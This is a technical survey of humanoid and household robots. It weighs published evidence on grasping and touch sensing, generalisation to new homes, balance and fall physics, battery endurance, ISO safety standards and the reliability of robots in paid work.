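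Tools move the point of contact away from the hand, which magnifies errors in the grip. If a 20 cm screwdriver tilts by 5 degrees in the gripper, its tip moves by about 1.7 cm. The gripper also has to resist twisting whenever the tip presses on something. The right movement can also change as the work goes on. A watering can gets lighter as it empties, and dried food needs more scrubbing than fresh food. These difficulties help explain why furniture assembly, which requires using tools, inserting parts and following a long plan, is still at the earliest stage.

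### What grippers, fingers and touch sensors add

A gripper with two parallel fingers is cheap and sturdy, and the policy has few movements to learn. But the gripper can't turn an object over while holding it. If the robot picks up a key the wrong way round, it has to rotate its wrist, pass the key to its other gripper, or put the key down and pick it up again.

Jointed fingers can do some of this in the hand. In the bedroom video, Figure's robot turns a pair of headphones in mid-air before placing them on a stand, and its thumb-tracing technique for towels would be difficult with two flat jaws. Figure also made the fingertips of its current robot, Figure 03, softer so that more of the surface touches the object, which steadies the grip. But every extra joint in a hand needs a drive and can break.

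Cameras can partly replace a sense of touch. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics, another developer of home robots, put a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers. When the gripper closes, the rubber on the fingers bends and the object may deform, so the pictures contain information about force. When a robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera can show the knife pressing into the bread.

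This should work best with soft objects, where a little extra force causes a visible change. When metal meets metal, the force can rise sharply before anything moves far enough to see. It is also hard to see the hand when it is inside a cupboard. Figure 03 has a camera in each palm for such cases, but no camera can see the end of a key inside a lock.

A touch sensor can measure pressure at the point of contact, even when a camera can't see it, and can help detect when an object starts to slip. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* claims that touch sensors and palm cameras let its robot pick out single pills, dispense precise amounts from a syringe, and take small parts out of clutter. Touch should help most in tasks like these, but Figure presents the sensors and cameras together, so the demonstrations don't show how much the touch sensors contributed.

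Robots can also get a basic sense of touch more cheaply than with sensitive fingertips. For parcel sorting, Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes feeding the forces that the robot exerts into its policy. The robot can then detect that it has hit something, though it gets much less detail than skin would provide. Holson regards touch technology as more expensive, more delicate and far less developed than cameras. Simple grippers with wrist cameras therefore look like the sensible place to start for a company that wants to sell household robots soon, even if they never manage every task.

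### Holson's fifteen challenges

Holson published his challenges in September 2025 as the "Humanoid Olympic Games", with bronze, silver and gold tasks that he demonstrated himself. The tasks ranged from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning a dress shirt and hanging it up. He expected robots to complete the first bronze tasks within a month or two, but thought the hardest tasks would take a year or more.

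Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks in about three months. Its robot washed windows, used a dog-waste bag and did several other tasks that Holson had expected to remain unsolved for longer. Rivière and Denain report that the company collected less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of its tasks and that the average success rate was about 52%.

The 11 completed challenges show that one company's robots could learn many different skills quickly, without new hands or touch sensors. This is strong evidence that such tasks don't each need their own engineering breakthrough. But completing a challenge is only weak evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, so it will probably produce a good video even though it fails almost half the time.

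The success rate matters more to anyone who wants the work done. A robot that fails half the time needs a person nearby to check the result and perhaps clean up. Some failures are harmless, such as a badly folded sock, but others leave a front door unlocked or peanut butter on the carpet.

The 52% also doesn't measure performance in unfamiliar places. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might stop the robot working. He has since published a harder set of challenges.

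### Thirty homes the robot had not seen

Figure's test of September 2026 measured what Holson's challenges did not. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, as its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced, and tested its Helix 2.5 model on three household tasks. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces the counts from Figure's chart:

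| Task | With human-behaviour data | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Make a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the model without the data, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

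The scoring was strict. A towel that the robot folded but didn't put in the basket counted as a failure, and so did any trial where a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. In the bed-making task, it had to spread the duvet smoothly and get both pillows and both upper corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed.

Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and excluded the toys, towels and bedding used in the test from its task-training data. An AI model checked for overlap, and a person then reviewed the result. Staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels without arranging them in fixed positions. The robot used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in the homes.

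However, Figure had already trained the robot on all three tasks in other places, and it used a separate version of the model for each. "Zero-shot", the company's term for the test, therefore means only that the homes and objects were new.

Whole-task scores are hard to compare across tasks of different lengths. The robot did worst with the toys, but it had to handle about 14 of them, and one failure meant the whole trial failed. If each toy were an independent attempt, a 40% success rate for 14 toys would mean about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives about 89% per towel, so the robot was probably better at picking up toys than at folding towels.

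By the same calculation, the robot would have managed about 81% of individual toys without the human-behaviour data. Adding the data cut failures per toy by a factor of about three, from 19% to 6%. The same improvement sounds more dramatic when described as an eightfold rise in success at the whole task. The per-toy figures are rough because failures probably cluster in difficult homes.

Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot costing around $20,000 could find a large consumer market if it folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability. To clear 14 toys 90% of the time, it would have to succeed with more than 99% of individual toys, which means cutting the remaining failures by another factor of about eight.

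Figure used the same design, task data and test conditions for both models and varied only the pretraining. The people scoring the trials did not know which model was running. With 140 trials per task, chance can't explain the gap between 67% and 11%, even allowing for several trials in each home.

But the weaker model started from random numbers, whereas many robot models, including Figure's previous one, Helix 02, start from a vision-language model. The test therefore shows that pretraining on human behaviour is much better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than starting from a vision-language model.

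The Chinese technology outlet ifanr reports in *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026) that Figure's Helix 2.5 needed half as much task data as Helix 02 and did as well in 30 new homes as Helix 02 did in a single place where Figure had collected training data. This suggests that the robot now loses little performance when it moves to a new home. It also means that Helix 02 was far from reliable even in a familiar place.

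Figure chose the tasks, homes and objects, set the scoring rules and reported the result itself. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent reviewers have checked the figures. The company released about four hours of video, which is much more than usual, but that averages only 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, so the video can't show the whole test at normal speed. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a clip in which the robot misses a toy, changes its angle and tries again without help. The robot takes more than five minutes to fold four towels.

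Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

### New rooms, new objects and new tasks

Companies often say that a robot "generalises" without saying whether the room, the object or the task differs from those in training. A robot that can make a familiar kind of bed in a new room may be unable to use an unfamiliar washing machine, and neither skill means that it can learn a new task such as cooking.

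The evidence is now strongest for transfer to new rooms. Figure's result agrees with the π0.5 experiment by Black and colleagues, although it came from a different robot and data source. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone because they come from competing companies, but each company tested its own robots, mostly on tidying, bedding and laundry. It is less clear how well the robots would do in homes that differ more, such as a crowded flat with narrow passages.

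Robots can also handle many new objects, as long as these resemble objects they know. Figure's towels and toys were new in this way, and Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 new items in a new home. Figure's *Helix* reports that an earlier model could handle thousands of objects it had never seen. New objects are easier to handle when the robot only has to pick them up, because many different grips will work. A new lock or coffee machine is harder, because the robot has to find out how it works before it can use it.

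Familiar objects can also be in unfamiliar states. A nearly full dishwasher leaves less room for a plate than an empty one, and a pan with burnt food has to be cleaned differently from one with fresh grease. Rivière and Denain found no tests of variations like these.

Robots have been tested least on new tasks. Helix 2.5 needed separate training data for each of its three chores. As of February 2026, no robot had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on recipes it already knew. A household has hundreds of small jobs, and collecting even nine hours of demonstrations for each would take a lot of work. The main evidence that this could change is Physical Intelligence's claim that π0.7 can do some tasks without task-specific training.

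Transferring a skill to a new robot is different from learning a new skill. π0.7 reportedly folded a T-shirt on an unfamiliar robot, but folding was not a new skill for the model. *RDT2*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes an attempt to control different robot arms without retraining, using more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a handheld device. This would let developers reuse data when they change the hardware, but it wouldn't give a robot any skill that is missing from the data.

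Holson estimates that each step towards broader transfer takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months. The owner of a structured workplace can avoid much of this extra data collection, but a builder or a householder can't. Neither Figure's tests in 30 homes nor Holson's challenges covered all three kinds of change at once.

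## Walking, battery life and safe contact with people

A humanoid making a bed has to lean over the mattress while it pulls the duvet, then walk round to the other side. Unlike an arm bolted to the floor, a legged robot has to keep its balance for as long as it works, using power it carries, and often near people it could fall on.

### How a legged robot stays upright

The centre of mass is the average position of a robot's weight, which in a standing humanoid is usually near the hips. The support area is the patch of floor inside a line drawn tightly around the feet. A robot standing still stays up as long as its centre of mass is above this area.

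Carole Franklin, who leads standards development at the US trade body A3, distinguishes between statically and dynamically stable robots in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. A statically stable robot, such as one on four wheels, stays up even when it is switched off. A dynamically stable robot, such as a two-legged humanoid, has to keep controlling its balance, and its joints give way without power.

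Suppose someone pushes sideways on a standing robot that doesn't step. The push turns the robot about the outer edge of its foot, and the robot's weight resists. The robot tips when the push exceeds

F = m × g × d / h

where m is the robot's mass, g is 9.8 m/s², d is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the support area, and h is the height of the push. For a 40 kg robot with d = 0.1 m and h = 1 m, F is about 39 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 4 kg bag. A child can push that hard.

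The formula assumes a rigid robot and a steady push. A robot can raise the limit by bracing. If it spreads its feet or leans towards the push until d is 0.2 m, the limit doubles to 78 newtons. But spreading its feet sideways doesn't help against a push from the front. Gripping a handrail also helps, because the rail carries some of the force.

The force needed to tip a humanoid rises in direct proportion to its weight. In the same posture, an average humanoid of 66 kg would tip at about 65 newtons, and one of 129 kg at about 126. But a heavier robot does more damage when it falls.

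Stepping does the most to restore balance, because it moves the support area to where the body is going. The robot has to step quickly, because with its centre of mass 1 m above the floor, its distance from the point of balance grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.32 seconds. Multiplying the robot's speed by that time, √(h/g), gives the minimum distance ahead of its centre of mass at which it needs support. If a shove leaves it moving at 0.5 m/s, that distance is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 m. The edge of its foot is only 0.1 m away, so it has to step, and a dense crowd may not leave it free floor to step on.

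A VLA that makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds is too slow for this. Legged robots therefore need a faster controller underneath.

### Balance trained in simulation

Figure's Helix 02 system divides control of the robot among three networks that run at different speeds. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction. The second turns camera images and touch readings into target positions for all the joints, 200 times a second. The fastest, System 0, keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. System 0 has 10 million parameters, compared with 3.3 billion in π0.

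System 0 learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, which Figure converted to fit the robot's joints. Reinforcement learning rewarded a simulated robot for matching these movements without falling. Figure ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. If each ran at real speed, one hour of training would provide about 23 years of practice.

A simulator never matches reality exactly. The real floor may be more slippery, or one motor a little weaker than its specification. Engineers therefore give each simulated copy of the robot different conditions, such as friction, weight or motor delay, a method called domain randomisation. The network has to learn movements that work across the whole range. If real conditions are within that range, the real robot should stay upright too. Figure claims that System 0 works on its real robots directly after this training, and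 that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

The method gives less protection against events outside the simulated range, such as a person hanging on the robot's arm. Figure doesn't say how often Helix 02 falls or how hard a push it withstands. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) found no published standard tests made for humanoids. They propose some, including measured pushes, walks over uneven ground and deliberate falls. Testers do regularly run four-legged robots through standard courses designed for rescue robots.

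### Why robots danced before they carried dishes

Robots could run, jump and do somersaults before they could reliably clear a table. Acrobatic movements are well suited to training in simulation because engineers know the robot's weight and joints, the floor is usually flat and hard, and software can easily detect a fall and score it as a failure. The robot also touches only the floor, so the simulation doesn't need to predict contact with other objects, which simulators do badly.

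According to Figure, most humanoids that jump, dance or do yoga replay a movement planned in advance, with little feedback, and the behaviour fails if a contact happens differently from the plan. Figure has an interest in making earlier systems look limited, but its explanation fits the videos. A dance is good evidence of strong motors and fast balance control, but poor evidence that the robot can walk through a room where people have left chairs in the way.

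Walking while handling objects is harder than doing either alone. Picking up a stack of plates moves the combined centre of mass forward, so the robot has to lean back. Taking a step then moves its hands relative to the cupboard. Engineers used to avoid this problem by making the robot stop, steady itself and reach before walking again. In Figure's dishwasher demonstration, the robot walked while holding dishes, and System 0 adjusted its balance as the load changed. The demonstration is more relevant to housework than a backflip, although it took place in one kitchen.

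### How long a battery lasts

A robot's working time follows from a simple energy budget:

working time = battery capacity / average power

For example, a 2 kWh battery lasts four hours in a robot that draws 500 watts on average. If heavier work raises the average to 1,000 watts, the battery lasts two hours. Doubling the battery's capacity doesn't quite double the running time, because the robot also has to carry the extra weight.

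Legs use a lot of battery power. A robot that stands with bent knees has to keep its motors pushing, and they turn electricity into heat even when nothing moves. A wheeled robot's frame supports its weight without using any power. Computers and sensors draw power in both kinds of robot.

Boston Dynamics (2026) reports that its humanoid, Atlas, runs for four hours, but only two with heavy lifting. Heavy lifting therefore roughly doubles its average power, which follows the same pattern as the example. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that Agility Robotics has chosen a battery that stores less energy but charges faster for Digit 5, the new model of its two-legged warehouse humanoid. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* gives a range of figures for humanoids as a class. The figures below for quadrupeds and wheeled robots come from Rivière and Denain's survey.

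| Robot | Working time on one charge | Time to restore power |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, ordinary work | 4 hours | 3 minutes to swap, 1.5 hours to charge |
| Atlas, heavy lifting | 2 hours | 3 minutes to swap, 1.5 hours to charge |
| Digit 5 | 90 minutes | 9 minutes to charge |
| Most humanoids | 2 to 4 hours | Varies |
| Best quadrupeds | 2 hours | Varies |
| Wheeled robots | 10 to 20 hours | Varies |

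The Atlas and Digit figures come from the manufacturers, who don't describe the test conditions. Lifting can halve battery life, so figures without a stated workload are hard to compare.

McKinsey counts a shift as eight to 12 hours, so almost any humanoid has to recharge or swap batteries during one. Swapping solves most of this problem. Atlas changes its own battery, and in eight hours of heavy lifting it would need three swaps, which would take nine minutes in total. Because a battery charges in 1.5 hours and lasts at least two hours, one spare per robot is enough in principle.

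Fast charging gives a similar result without spare batteries. If Digit 5 works for 90 minutes and charges for nine, it can work almost 22 hours a day, consistent with the more than 20 hours Agility Robotics claims in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. The previous model worked two minutes for every minute of charging, or 16 hours a day. But a robot that charges in a tenth of its working time needs a charger that delivers at least ten times the robot's average power. A robot that draws 500 watts would need at least 5 kW, more than an ordinary household socket can supply.

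Both solutions need a station nearby. If the charger were ten minutes' walk from the work, Digit 5 would spend 20 of its 90 minutes walking, and its useful time would fall to about 17 hours a day. Chargers can go beside the aisles in a warehouse, but a building site or a street may have nowhere to put one. These figures for useful time are upper limits because they leave out breakdowns and other downtime.

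### Heat, rain, dust and stairs

Boston Dynamics rates Atlas for temperatures from −20 to 40 °C and rates its protection against dust and water as IP67. The 6 means no dust gets in, and the 7 means the robot survives a short time under shallow water. Rain shouldn't damage a robot with this rating, but it can still make the ground slippery and leave drops on a camera lens. The rating doesn't measure whether the robot can do its job in those conditions.

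Dust and reflections can disrupt a robot's perception even indoors, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A wet or polished floor reflects lights and furniture, and the robot's software may register the reflection as an object or miscalculate where the floor is.

Heat limits how long a robot can work continuously. Its motors and computers produce heat, which is harder to remove when the surrounding air is warm. Sealing the body against water also keeps cooling air out of the joints. McKinsey notes that better thermal design prevents robots from slowing down late in a shift. A robot that does well in a four-minute video may therefore have to slow down in its third hour, so endurance tests on hot days are more informative than a temperature range on a specification sheet.

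Slopes reduce the margin in the tipping formula. If a robot stood perpendicular to the surface of a 5-degree slope, a centre of mass 1 m up would shift about 9 cm towards the downhill edge of its feet. That is nearly all of the 10 cm margin in the earlier example, so the robot has to lean uphill.

Stairs are harder because the robot can only put its feet on the treads. While one foot is in the air, the support area is the size of the other foot. A robot that stumbles on the way down has to find a lower tread while its body is already falling. Climbing takes little energy. Lifting a 90 kg robot one 3 m storey takes about 2,650 joules, or 0.7 watt-hours, which is a tiny fraction of a 2 kWh battery even if the motors waste most of the energy they use. A fall down the same stairs would release the same 2,650 joules.

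Still, stairs are one of the better arguments for legs, because ordinary wheeled robots can't climb them. McKinsey reports that humanoid robots have shown an advantage on stairs and catwalks in early trials at hazardous industrial sites. People can keep away from the robot at these sites, so a fall mostly endangers the robot.

### Why switching the robot off can be dangerous

Factories have traditionally protected people from robots by fencing the robots off or, where people and robots share a space, by limiting the robot's force and speed so that a collision is unlikely to injure anyone. In either case, an emergency stop can cut the power and lock the joints, because a fixed arm stays where it is.

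A two-legged robot can't use this last resort safely. Prather and Keller point out that engineers have to assume a humanoid could topple even with every joint locked. If the joints aren't locked, it may slump.

The energy of a fall is the robot's weight multiplied by the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 70 kg robot and a drop of 0.9 m, this is 70 × 9.8 × 0.9, or about 620 joules. The same robot walking at 1 m/s has only 35 joules of kinetic energy. Making a humanoid walk slowly therefore does little to reduce the danger of it falling on someone, which is its most dangerous kind of contact. The floor and the robot's own frame would absorb some of the 620 joules, but a child underneath could still be badly hurt. Prather and Keller add that nearly all humanoids have hard metal, carbon-fibre or plastic surfaces.

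Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that, in the company's own deployments, Digit could fall if it lost contact with its safety controller, which was then kept outside the robot. The company later put a safety computer inside Digit and added a category 1 stop. As heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains, this kind of stop keeps the motors powered until Digit has come to rest without falling, then cuts the power.

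This handles a software fault or a lost connection, but not a battery or motor failure, because the robot needs both to stop itself. Its movements while stopping can also be a hazard. For example, an arm that swings out to keep the robot balanced may hit the person who pressed the button.

Digit 5 has more options. Its sensors detect people, and it can walk round them, stop or sit down. A separate safety controller triggers the response if someone comes too close. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, contrasts this with a robot that switches off and has to restart. If sitting down lowers the robot's centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.4 m, it removes more than half the energy of a possible fall before the person arrives.

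Atlas also relies on distance. Boston Dynamics says the robot pauses when someone comes within a set radius and waits for them to pass. The company has also added padding and reduced the places where a finger could get caught. The radius has to allow for a fall as well as the reach of the arms, because a robot 1.8 m tall can land on someone almost 1.8 m away even after its feet have stopped. Waiting takes a few seconds in a quiet aisle, but a robot that paused for every passer-by on a busy pavement would hardly move.

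None of these measures lets a robot take hold of somebody. Prather and Keller give the example of helping an elderly person out of bed, which is outside the existing rules for robots that share a workspace with people. The robot would have to balance both its own body and the person's, which can move unexpectedly.

### What the safety standards cover

Most of the relevant rules come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its standards are voluntary, but customers and regulators often require them. The existing standards were written for robots that have a fixed base or stay upright without power.

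| Standard | What it covers | Gap for a legged humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Force and pressure when a robot touches a worker | A robot falling on someone |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that have to balance |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Industrial work, and balancing by stepping |
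| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial robots that have to balance | Homes, streets and other public places |

ISO 10218, the main standard for factory robots, had a major overhaul in 2025 (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025), but the revision didn't solve the balance problem. According to the original proposal for ISO 25785-1, posted by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and no existing standard covers self-balancing industrial robots.

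ISO/TS 15066 gives contact limits for force-limited robots. The limits depend on the part of the body, because a bump that is harmless to a thigh could injure a face. According to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website, ISO has now merged the document into the second part of ISO 10218. The limits are still useful for a humanoid's arms, but adjusting the arm motors alone cannot keep the force safe if the whole robot falls on a person.

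ISO approved work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish it around May 2028. The draft was still under committee review in September 2026, according to TecnoAndroid, and 89 member countries can vote on it after that.

ISO's draft applies only to workplaces that bar or limit public access, so even after publication it won't establish whether a humanoid is safe in a kitchen or on a street. It also excludes robots whose travel a person controls entirely from a distance, and it doesn't cover the hazards of extreme climates or underground work.

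A deeper difficulty is proving that balance control is safe. Factories usually rate a safety system by its number of dangerous failures per hour. ISO 10218 typically requires less than one per million hours (a level called PL d). This measure works for a relay or a brake, but Prather and Keller argue that it is a poor fit for balance, because a robot can fall on a slippery enough floor even when every part is working. They recommend also testing whether the robot succeeds at particular movements in particular conditions, as makers of self-driving cars already do.

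Experience so far can't replace such tests. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. If there had been no dangerous failures in that time, we could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about one per 22,000 hours. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours would take roughly 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, using the robot in question in the same kind of workplace.

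*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, while fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity. China's industry ministry has a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028. These would include common ways to grade what the robots can do, which would help buyers compare them.

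### Where humanoids work without fences

There is little sign that any factory or warehouse routinely lets two-legged humanoids work freely among its staff in 2026. Agility's record is the most informative because the company has paying customers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it operates at nine customer sites, including ones run by the logistics company GXO and by Toyota in Canada. Its earlier robots all had to work behind barriers. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about these robots, describes the barriers as about waist high.

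Digit 5 is Agility's first robot designed to work without a protective enclosure. The reason for this design is partly commercial. An Agility executive told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. Customers can get early access in the first half of 2027, and Agility expects general sales by the end of that year.

Boston Dynamics lists "fenceless guarding" as a feature of Atlas. The term describes what the robot can do when it detects a person, not whether a customer has assessed the risks and removed the fence. Figure's test in 30 homes was a company trial, with people ready to step in.

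Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their enclosures within about 18 months, or by spring 2028. If Agility keeps to its schedule, the first ones will leave before ISO 25785-1 is ready. This needn't be reckless, since manufacturers can still assess the risks themselves and hire outside assessors. But each company will have to make its own case that its robot is safe enough, and customers will find it hard to compare those cases.

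Robots will probably first work without fences in warehouses and factories where trained workers know what the robot does when they approach. A home has children, pets and clutter, and nobody there has had safety training. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells data services to AI developers, says in Koetsier's article that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to learn from rare failures. His company would profit from closing that gap, but self-driving cars have operated among the public for much longer.

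A heavy, wide wheeled base avoids part of the problem, because a humanoid on one can stay upright when its power is cut. It can also work for longer on a charge. It may still tip if it reaches too far with a heavy load, and it can't use stairs. On a flat warehouse floor or in a single-storey home, wheels seem a good trade-off until somebody can measure how often the legged version falls.

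## Getting through a working shift: reliability, speed and cost

A humanoid that stays upright and recharges quickly still has to do its job correctly hundreds of times a day. On a job that takes 76 seconds, a robot with a 98% success rate fails about once an hour, and in a factory someone has to deal with each failure.

### Why small failures add up

The calculation for Figure's 61 dishwasher actions applies to any long task. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently and without retries, the robot completes the whole task with probability

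pⁿ

With p = 0.99, a robot would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). It would get through any five consecutive steps 95% of the time, so a short video with nothing faked could make it look nearly perfect even though it fails the full task about four times in ten. To complete 99% of its 50-step tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99.98% of the steps.

Many factory jobs have only a few steps, but failures add up over a shift. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and electric car maker, has been testing a humanoid robot at a station that supplies nuts for car assembly. According to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026), the robot succeeded in 90.2% of operations during a three-hour run in March 2026. Four months later, Xiaomi claimed 98%, compared with about 99% for people.

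At one operation every 76 seconds, an eight-hour shift has about 379 operations. The robot would fail about 37 times per shift at its March rate and almost eight times at its newer rate, while a person would fail fewer than four times. The robot has improved quickly, but it still fails twice as often as a person. Its success rate was only 90% on two newer jobs, sorting flexible console panels and folding empty containers.

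Robots can do much better than pⁿ if they notice their mistakes and try again. Let d be the chance that the robot notices a failed step and r the chance that a second attempt works. With one retry allowed, the success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p) × d × r

For a 50-step task with p = 0.99, this gives:

| Chance of noticing a failure (d) | Chance that the retry works (r) | Success per step | Success over 50 steps |
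|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not applicable | 99% | 61% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.5% | 78% |
| 90% | 50% | 99.45% | 76% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.89% | 95% |
| 100% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.5% |

Noticing failures matters more than retrying many times. If the robot notices 90% of its failures, unlimited retries raise the total success rate only from 94.7% to 95.1%, because nearly all the remaining failures went unnoticed. A retry is also less likely to work if the cause of the failure, such as oil on the part, is still there. Some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, make a retry impossible.

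A second AI model can check a robot's proposed movements for mistakes before the robot makes them. In Anthropic's tests of general-purpose models supervising a VLA, newer models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. Earlier models had interfered in ways that lost most of the benefit of using the VLA. A supervisor that rejects good movements can therefore do more harm than the errors it prevents.

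### Downtime and the time between failures

Downtime is the time when a robot should be working but can't. Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is the total working time divided by the number of failures. Together with the average time a repair takes, it gives the robot's availability, which is the share of scheduled time when it can work:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + average repair time)

Two robots with the same availability can need different amounts of attention. A robot that stops for one minute every two hours is available 99.2% of the time, but somebody has to be nearby throughout the shift. A robot that runs for 500 hours and then takes four hours to repair has the same availability, but it needs only a technician a few times a year and perhaps a spare robot.

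Industrial equipment is commonly expected to be 99.99% reliable, which engineers call "four nines". That means about three seconds of downtime in an eight-hour shift if it measures availability, or one failure in 10,000 operations if it measures success rate. At Xiaomi's pace, that failure rate would mean about one failure every 26 shifts.

The best-documented humanoid in paid work is still well short of this. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (storage boxes) at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* gives its accuracy as about 98%, a figure that also comes from Agility. If 2% of totes went wrong, Digit would have failed about 2,000 times, compared with ten times at 99.99% accuracy. Agility doesn't explain what it counts as accurate, so some of these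 failures may have been small errors that Digit corrected itself.

Agility's fleet software also tracks the average time between incidents. A buyer could use that figure to see how often Digit needs attention, but the company doesn't seem to publish it.

A robot in good working order can still stand idle because of a bad network. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, a talk by two Agility engineers (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026), describes Digit as a machine with limited computing power on unreliable WiFi, connected to a control system in the cloud.

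Downtime also spreads along a production line. If 15 machines in a row are each available 98% of the time and there is no stock of parts between them, all 15 will be running at once only 74% of the time. Factories can keep a few finished parts between stations so that a short stop doesn't halt everything, but these parts take up space and don't help with long stops.

### What robots in paid work have achieved

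Companies supply most of the figures for working robots, even when an analyst or a journalist reports them. Rivière and Denain collected the evidence on Amazon's Vulcan, Boston Dynamics' Stretch, and DYNA Robotics, which makes laundry-folding robots. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is the company's own account of its test with BMW. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* covers the Kuavo humanoids that Leju Robotics supplies to ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, relays Financial Times reporting on UBTech's Walker S2. Леви gives the timescale for Digit in *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*.

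| Robot and user | Task | Amount of work | Speed compared with a person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan, Amazon | Picking and storing varied goods | Not given | Close to human | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% |
| Stretch, Gap and others | Unloading heavy boxes | Not given | Apparently faster | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% |
| DYNA, Monster Laundry | Folding towels | 200,000 towels in three months | About 60%, measured on napkins | 99% accepted |
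| Figure 02, BMW | Loading sheet metal for welding | 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours in 11 months | Not published | Not published |
| Digit, GXO | Moving totes | 100,000 totes in about 18 months | Not published | About 98% |
| Kuavo, ZhaoFeng | Loading bearing parts | 60,000 parts and about 1,000 hours in a year | About 40% | Above 98% |
| Walker S2, various factories | Moving parts, stacking boxes, checking for defects | Not given | 30–50% | Not published |

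The strongest results come from robots built for one kind of job. Vulcan is a fixed arm that can move only slightly up, down and sideways, and it works in an area that people don't enter. Stretch handles almost nothing but boxes. The success rates for both robots are estimates from roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed, so they are less certain than logged counts. But companies keep using these robots in warehouses, which they probably wouldn't do if the robots often failed.

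DYNA has evidence from both an endurance test and paid work. In the 24-hour test, its robot folded more than 850 napkins with 99.4% success and no human intervention, or about one napkin every 102 seconds. The company claims this is 60% of human speed, which would mean a person needs about a minute per napkin. That seems slow unless the fold was elaborate.

The figure of 200,000 towels is harder to interpret because it isn't clear how many robots folded them. A single robot working 20 hours a day would have needed to fold one every 33 seconds, about three times faster than in the napkin test. Either the system had become that much faster or several robots shared the work. The towels and napkins were also uniform, which makes them much easier to fold than a family's washing.

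Figure's test at BMW in Spartanburg, South Carolina, was smaller than its publicity suggested. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive claimed that a "fleet" was already doing the carmaker's work from end to end. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that one robot had only practised outside production hours until sometime in March, when a single robot began doing the same limited job during production. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) counts two robots over the whole project. BMW Group says the work contributed to more than 30,000 cars over ten months.

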